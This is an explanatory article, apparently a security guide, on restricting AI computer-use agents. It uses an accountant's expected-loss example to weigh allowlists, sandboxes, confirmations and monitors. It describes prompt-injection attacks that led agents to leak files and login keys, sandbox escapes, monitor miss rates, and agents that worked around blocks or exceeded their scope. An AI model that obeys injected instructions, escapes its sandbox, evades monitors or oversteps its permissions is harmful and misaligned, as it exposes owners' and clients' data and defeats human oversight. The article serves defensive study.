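| Workbooks | All within reach | One copy |
| Password manager | The agent cannot operate it | Gone |
| Cloud backup | It still uploads any file the agent changes | Gone |
| Terminal | The agent cannot operate it, but a spreadsheet macro might run commands | A macro might run commands, but would find only the one folder |

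She has to email the finished workbook to the client herself. She also needs a harness that can control the virtual machine from outside, as in OpenAI's sample program. If she installed the whole agent inside the virtual machine, it would need to connect to its provider, so she would have to allow that connection and block all others.

The expected-loss formula, filled in here with invented figures, shows what each step contributes. As before, an attempt has a 50% chance of happening each year and a 2% chance of succeeding. Leaking one client's tax file costs $5,000, and spoiling one workbook costs $250. Without a network connection, the agent can only spoil its copy of the tax file. If the accountant checks the results before using them, that costs $500 in repeated work. The chances of damage stay at 30% for tax files and 20% for workbooks.

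| Arrangement | Average loss after a success | Expected loss per year | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full desktop | $80,000 | $800 | $330,000 |
| Allowlist alone | $62,000 | $620 | $210,000 |
| Allowlist and one folder, with a network | $1,550 | $15.50 | $5,250 |
| Allowlist and one folder, no network | $200 | $2 | $750 |

The allowlist alone removes less than a quarter of the expected loss, because the tax files are the most valuable asset and the agent can still open them with the spreadsheet program and PDF reader. This estimate probably understates the allowlist's value, since stealing the files would be harder without a browser or an email program. Confining the agent to one folder reduces the expected loss the most, and cutting off the network then removes most of the remainder.

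The last row assumes that no attack escapes the virtual machine. If one successful attack in a hundred did escape and gained access to the full desktop, the expected loss would rise from $2 to about $10 a year, and escapes would account for most of that loss.

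## What restriction prevents, what it leaves open and what it costs

A jailbreak would be tolerable if the agent could then do only minor harm to its owner and everyone else. The accountant's restricted agent comes close, since an attacker who takes complete control of it can only spoil some copies and waste her afternoon. But the agent also can't send an email, look up a tax rule or open a second client's file, and people buy agents to do that kind of work. Each ability she restores also brings back some of the danger.

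### Ways around the list of programs

Programs on an allowlist can start programs that aren't on it, as in Anthropic's example of the email link that opens in Chrome. Hiding the new window from Claude doesn't help if the browser has already sent stolen text in the URL it requested. The same click does nothing in the virtual machine, which has no browser or network connection.

Some permitted programs are nearly as powerful as a terminal. Claude Code shows the same warning for code editors such as VS Code as it does for terminals, "equivalent to shell access", because an editor can usually run commands as well as edit text. Spreadsheet programs can also run small programs, called macros. On the accountant's ordinary user account, a macro might open other clients' files or contact a website. Spreadsheet programs often block macros until the user allows them, but this gives little protection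 against an agent that can click the button to allow them.

Approving commands one at a time has the same problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The command is short and looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

A sandbox closes most of these gaps because its rules also cover any program that an approved program starts. However, an agent may have routes outside the sandbox. Since 6 October 2026, new Claude Cowork tasks on Anthropic's individual plans have run on the company's servers, in a temporary environment that cannot reach the owner's home or office network. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns that this isolation limits where Claude's code runs, but not what Claude reads or does. Claude can still read email through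 a connected account, change files in folders the owner has connected, and browse the web. The owner's limits on network destinations don't apply to web searches or connectors.

An agent can also leak files through a permitted destination. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a flaw that outsiders reported in Cowork. The sandbox allowed traffic to Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. Hidden instructions in a file led Claude to upload other files from the same folder to an attacker's account on that service. Anthropic has since blocked traffic that doesn't belong to the user's own session, and now regards approving an address as allowing every function available there. If the accountant lets her agent contact her cloud storage company, she may also be letting it contact every other customer's storage.

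### Harm inside a permitted program

Suppose the accountant adds an email program to the virtual machine, so that the agent can send finished workbooks, and allows it to connect only to her mail server. A hijacked agent could send her clients false invoices from her real address. It would open a message, type and press Send, as it does in normal use. This would break none of the rules that the allowlist and the sandbox set for programs, files and destinations.

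*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. Whether an email asking a client for $4,000 is fraudulent depends on what the client owes and whose account number the email gives. A milder version of the problem occurs in ordinary work. Several software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed inside the workspace they had been allowed but did more than they had been asked to do.

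Narrower permissions remove some of these harms. According to Anthropic, Cowork can give Claude read-only access to a folder, or let it change files but not delete them. The accountant could have her agent write drafts that she sends herself, or let it write only to the client whose folder it has. Either rule would prevent the mass fraud, provided she reads any drafts before sending them, but neither would detect a wrong account number in a letter to the permitted client.

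Even the agent with no network connection can harm someone through its owner. It could change a total in the workbook, and the accountant would then email the error to the client herself. The earlier estimate of $500 in repeated work for a spoiled tax file depends on her checking the results. That may be optimistic, since *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research in which people rarely noticed a compromised agent deceiving them.

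### Owners who lift the limits

An owner who jailbreaks her own agent can usually remove its limits too, unless someone else enforces them. So the virtual machine that the accountant set up to protect herself won't stop her from defrauding her clients.

Providers enforce some limits. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, used a browser on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains that the company blocked the agent from certain websites associated with harmful or illegal activity. Users could not turn off this block from their own computers. OpenAI also planned to monitor for abuse and act against users who broke its rules.

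Other protections mainly help careless owners. In Cowork's "Skip all approvals" mode, nothing checks Claude's actions, but Claude still has to ask before it permanently deletes a file. A malicious owner can agree. Anthropic designed Claude Code's auto mode, the automatic check described earlier, never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. An individual user can get around this by leaving auto mode or typing the command herself. An employee may not be able to change modes, because company administrators can lock the settings for everyone.

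These restrictions don't affect someone who runs an open-weight model with their own harness, and they do little to prevent harm that needs only words, since a user can copy a fraudulent letter out of a chat window and send it by hand. The model's refusals matter most in these cases. In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT agent correctly refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transferring money between accounts, compared with 98% for the version of Operator built on o3.

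Owners with no bad intentions also lift limits because the limits slow them down. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing rule that let some terminal commands run without approval. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python that can run any code they receive, which is nearly as permissive. These users are mostly programmers, and they loosened approval requests but may not have loosened a sandbox. Even so, a limit that depends on the owner's patience is likely to weaken over time.

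An attacker can also get the owner to give the harmful instruction. In a February 2026 test at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee an ordinary-looking request for help, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among routine steps, the prompt told Claude to send stored login keys to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Its defences check for actions that conflict with the user's wishes, but the user had entered this request. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network connections would have prevented the theft. So even if the accountant trusts herself completely, she has a reason to choose limits she can't remove with one click.

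### Flaws in the sandbox itself

Researchers at the company Accomplish AI found that Claude could escape Cowork's local virtual machine on a Mac and reach sensitive files on the computer itself, as OECD's *Claude Cowork AI Escapes Sandbox, Exposes Sensitive Mac Files* (2026) recorded in July. The OpenAI models described earlier, which escaped from a test environment that month, compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

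A sandbox can also fail because someone set it up wrong. OpenAI reports that Irregular, a company that tests models for it, told models in one exercise that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic's contractor had made much the same mistake. Since even specialists make this mistake, the accountant should not assume that her own virtual machine is isolated just because she intended it to be.

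Anthropic reported in May 2026 that the widely used parts of its sandboxes had held up, while the parts it had built itself had failed. This is a reason to choose a well-tested virtual machine over a new one, although Anthropic wrote this two months before the news of the Cowork escape.

The earlier example supposed that one successful attack in a hundred escapes, but escapes can account for most of the loss at a much lower rate. With the same costs, $200 inside the virtual machine and $80,000 on the full desktop, and with *e* as the share of successful attacks that escape, the average loss is

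(1 − *e*) × $200 + *e* × $80,000

The second term exceeds the first once *e* passes about 0.25%, or one attack in 400. Above that rate, she would gain more from keeping the virtual machine up to date than from tightening the rules inside it. The figures are invented, but the same thing happens whenever the sandbox separates a small loss from a very large one.

The share will also probably change. An ordinary malicious email contains no way to escape the sandbox, but a jailbroken agent could look for a flaw by itself. GPT-6.2 Astra did original security research when it broke into AISI's simulated company network, so this year's models may be able to escape a sandbox that contained last year's.

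### What the limits cost

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) at Accomplish AI measured how restrictions affect an agent's work. Their benchmark, Boundary-Bench, released in August 2026, adds security limits to an existing set of 89 terminal tasks. They ran 12 combinations of a model and a harness on every task, three times at each of three levels.

At the first level, the agent had administrator rights, an open network and a file system it could change. The second level removed only the administrator rights. The strictest level also limited the agent to a fixed list of 205 internet domains, made most of the file system read-only and blocked the remaining ways to gain extra rights. Nobody told the agents about the limits, so they learned of them from error messages.

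Every combination succeeded less often and cost more at the strictest level. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its cost rose by 167.3%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 points, and its cost rose by 21.4%. GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest rise in cost, 16.0%, but its success rate fell by 18.0 points. With three attempts per task, small differences between models mean little.

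Part of the loss was unavoidable because the strictest limits made seven tasks impossible. The table shows the results for the other 82 tasks, as a percentage of runs.

| Outcome | No limits | No administrator rights | Strictest limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5 | 66.9 | 65.1 |
| Ran out of time | 12.0 | 14.5 | 16.4 |
| Wrong solution | 12.8 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Stopped early | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

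Removing administrator rights accounted for about three quarters of the lost success (5.6 of 7.4 points). The network and file limits, together with the tighter controls on rights, reduced success by only another 1.8 points on these tasks. An owner who has already moved an agent to an ordinary account may therefore find that adding these restrictions reduces success less than expected, provided the job is still possible.

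The limits also affected some tasks much more than others. For 50 of the 82 tasks, the benchmark's reference solution still worked under the strictest limits, and the agents' success rate barely fell, from 73.8% to 71.8%. For the other 32, Davidovich and colleagues had to write a new solution that respected the limits. On those, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and the average cost rose to about 2.6 times its original level. Someone can therefore estimate the effect in advance by checking whether the usual way of doing a job needs anything the limits forbid. Copying totals from a bank statement into a workbook doesn't, so the accountant's agent should lose little on that job. The accountant mainly loses the time she spends copying files in and emailing results out.

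The agents rarely gave up when the limits blocked them. About a third of the runs with usable records at the strictest level included at least one blocked action, and runs that met a network block averaged 10.5 such blocks. The researchers read 200 runs of two tasks whose typical cost had roughly tripled, and found that nearly all of the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a tool from its source code when the agent couldn't download it. The workarounds kept the success rate at 84% on one task, but on the other it fell from 90% to 29%.

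*Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another path after someone denies them permission. This persistence is useful in an honest agent but worrying in a hijacked one, because it would lead the agent to test its restrictions. If the accountant's records show a blocked action, she should therefore check what the agent tried next.

Boundary-Bench's agents worked in a terminal, so the results may not carry over to agents that click through windows. Its limits were meant to prevent tampering and left every file readable. The accountant most needs to keep the agent from reading other clients' files, and the test did not measure how much that would hinder the agent's work. Davidovich and colleagues also did not test whether their limits would stop an attacker.

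Isolation also makes an agent harder for companies to oversee, because the security software on their computers can't monitor activity inside a virtual machine. Customers asked Anthropic about this when they evaluated Cowork. Anthropic responded by letting administrators export the agent's records afterwards, which it admits is not the same as live monitoring.

### Confirmations

Restriction can't separate honest invoices from false ones, so the actions it allows need another check. The oldest such check is to make the agent ask its owner before acting.

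OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to ask before taking any action with outside effects. In OpenAI's tests, the agent asked before 91.0% of relevant actions, though OpenAI believes flaws in the test made this figure too low. Among the most serious actions, it asked before every financial transaction, every change to document access and 99.9% of high-stakes messages.

These results concern accidental mistakes, such as buying the wrong product. They do not show how often the agent would ask for confirmation after a jailbreak or an injection, and asking was a behavior the model had learned. In the same document, OpenAI reports that the agent resisted in 67% of tests where hidden instructions told it to fetch private data and leak it. An attacker who can persuade a model to steal data may also persuade it not to tell the user. A confirmation is more dependable when the harness requires it, because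 the model then cannot skip it.

Either way, a person has to read the question. The Anthropic testers described earlier rarely caught a dangerous command and did worse as the session went on. That decline is a sign of approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many harmless ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. It also describes work at Google DeepMind in which researchers anticipate that attackers will wear people down on purpose or give them harmless-looking summaries to approve.

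Fatigue is only part of the explanation. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action separately allowed about 40% of those seven. Eighteen requests are unlikely to exhaust anyone, so many participants must have misunderstood the extra actions or seen no harm in them.

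A second group in the experiment had an AI model review each action, and about 46% of the excessive ones went ahead. A third group set rules beforehand for four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things, with a choice of "allow", "ask" or "never". This group did worst, with about 60% of excessive actions going ahead. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and they usually approved the action when asked. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

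The participants had no real money or files at risk, and the excessive actions came from the agent, not from an attacker trying to disguise them. Yan's result still matters for the accountant because a rule protects her only if it settles the question in advance, as "Never email anyone but this client" does. If the rule is "Ask me before emailing", her protection depends on how carefully she reads each request at the end of the workday.

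*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that referring more decisions to a person can make a system less safe, because each request uses up some of that person's attention. If a harness asks about every action, the person is more likely to have stopped reading the requests by the time a dangerous one arrives.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before starting work, but only 3% of requests to approve a single action. Some of those rejections are surely about taste, not safety. Approving a plan also doesn't help if a prompt injection redirects the agent halfway through, so the owner would still need to separately confirm the few actions she couldn't undo.

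### Monitors

A monitor is a second model or program that checks the agent's actions, and it doesn't get tired. CUAHarm tested four models as monitors on the harmful tasks described earlier. At each step, the monitor received the agent's latest action, the user's instruction and the agent's written reasoning, and classified the task as malicious or not. A single alarm at any step counted as a successful detection.

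On average, the monitors caught 77% of the harmful computer tasks, compared with about 94% of common malicious prompts such as requests for fake news. Tian and colleagues think this is because a chatbot's answer is complete in itself, while an agent's harm is spread over many small actions. For example, copying a folder of pictures could be a backup or the first step of a theft.

Without the instruction and the reasoning, the average fell to about 65%. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the second leaves out tasks the agent refused immediately. Newer monitors were not clearly better. Claude Sonnet 4 did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o beat both. Detection improved by up to 13% when the monitor summarized each interaction and then judged the summaries together.

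The 77% figure is less reassuring than it looks. The monitors could read instructions that openly asked for harm, but if a hidden message hijacks the accountant's agent, her own instruction is innocent. The figure also gives full credit for alarms raised after the agent had already done the damage. A monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%, and the researchers didn't report how often theirs flagged harmless tasks, so nobody can tell how much honest work they would have interrupted.

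Anthropic's auto mode compares each action with what the user has asked for, and ignores the agent's explanations and everything the agent has read. An attacker who controls the agent's words therefore can't use them to influence the monitor, as Li and colleagues found was possible in other systems. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in March 2026 auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far while trying to help. Because that 17% is only nine cases, the true rate could easily be 10% or 25%.

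In most of the misses Anthropic examined, auto mode had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. This weakness is serious when the harm happens inside a permitted program. If the accountant tells her agent to chase unpaid invoices, a monitor might treat that as consent to an email demanding money, no matter whose account the money goes to.

Other tests had mixed results. Anthropic reports that the share of attacks auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7% after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with artificial examples and helped improve it. Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt injection attempts against Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% of these attacks succeeded without auto mode, so the result is mostly evidence of the models' own resistance.

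Auto mode also doesn't check everything. In Claude Code, changes to files inside the project folder skip the main check, because programmers normally keep a history of their files and can reverse a bad edit. The accountant may have no such history for her workbooks. Anthropic also warns that when Claude controls the screen in Cowork, the permission checks that cover its other tools don't apply. Harm done by clicking inside an approved program is therefore among the hardest to catch.

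To see how a monitor changes the expected loss in the example, suppose the accountant gives the restricted agent her email account back and the invented costs stay the same. The monitor in the table misses either 23% of attacks, as in CUAHarm, or 11%, as auto mode did in Anthropic's experiment with testers.

| Arrangement | Expected loss per year | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| One folder, no network | $2 | $750 |
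| One folder and email | $105.50 | $35,250 |
| One folder and email, monitor misses 23% | About $24 | $35,250 |
| One folder and email, monitor misses 11% | About $12 | $35,250 |

In this calculation, a monitor, like better refusals, makes a loss less likely but no smaller. It is worth having, because email is useful and the better monitor removes almost nine tenths of the expected loss. However, both miss rates come from tests on terminal commands. A monitor might miss a politely worded false invoice far more often, especially if the attacker has practised on it.

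### Which attackers and which victims

Anthropic divides the risks of agents by whether they start with the user, the model itself, or an outside attacker. A sandbox limits the damage in all three cases, as long as the agent can't escape it. The cases differ in who can change the sandbox's settings and in whether the victim's property is inside it.

| Who causes the harm | Who suffers | How much restriction helps |
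|---|---|---|
| An outsider, through hidden text | The owner and her clients | Most, if the agent can't both open private files and send them |
| Nobody; the agent makes a mistake | The owner | A lot, except for the files she has shared |
| An outsider who tricks the owner into typing a request | The owner and her clients | A lot, if she can't lift the limits with a click |
| A guest at an unlocked laptop | The owner and her clients | A lot if changing the limits needs a password, and little otherwise |
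| An employee | The employer and its customers | A lot, if an administrator sets the limits |
| The owner | Her own clients | Hardly at all |
| The owner | Strangers | Hardly at all, unless the provider enforces the limits |

Restriction is most valuable against an outsider who writes to the accountant. This attacker can't change her settings and usually doesn't know what they are. If he hijacks an agent that can access only one client's folder and has no network connection, he gets nothing he can use or sell. The same limits protect the other clients, since the agent can't access their files. Those clients are much less protected once the agent can send email, because the attacker needs only their addresses to have it send them false invoices.

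The guest and the employee are in between. A guest who finds the agent running in its virtual machine can misuse one folder, or the whole laptop if they can also approve new programs. Most of the difference comes from a password prompt, which takes the accountant a few seconds each time she changes a setting.

Restriction protects people least when the computer's owner is the attacker. The accountant's clients gave her their records to use, and no setting on her laptop can distinguish using them for a tax return from using them for fraud. Strangers are slightly better protected, because attacking their networks takes skill that she may lack and would then have to get from a model. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the provider can close her account or refuse to supply that skill.
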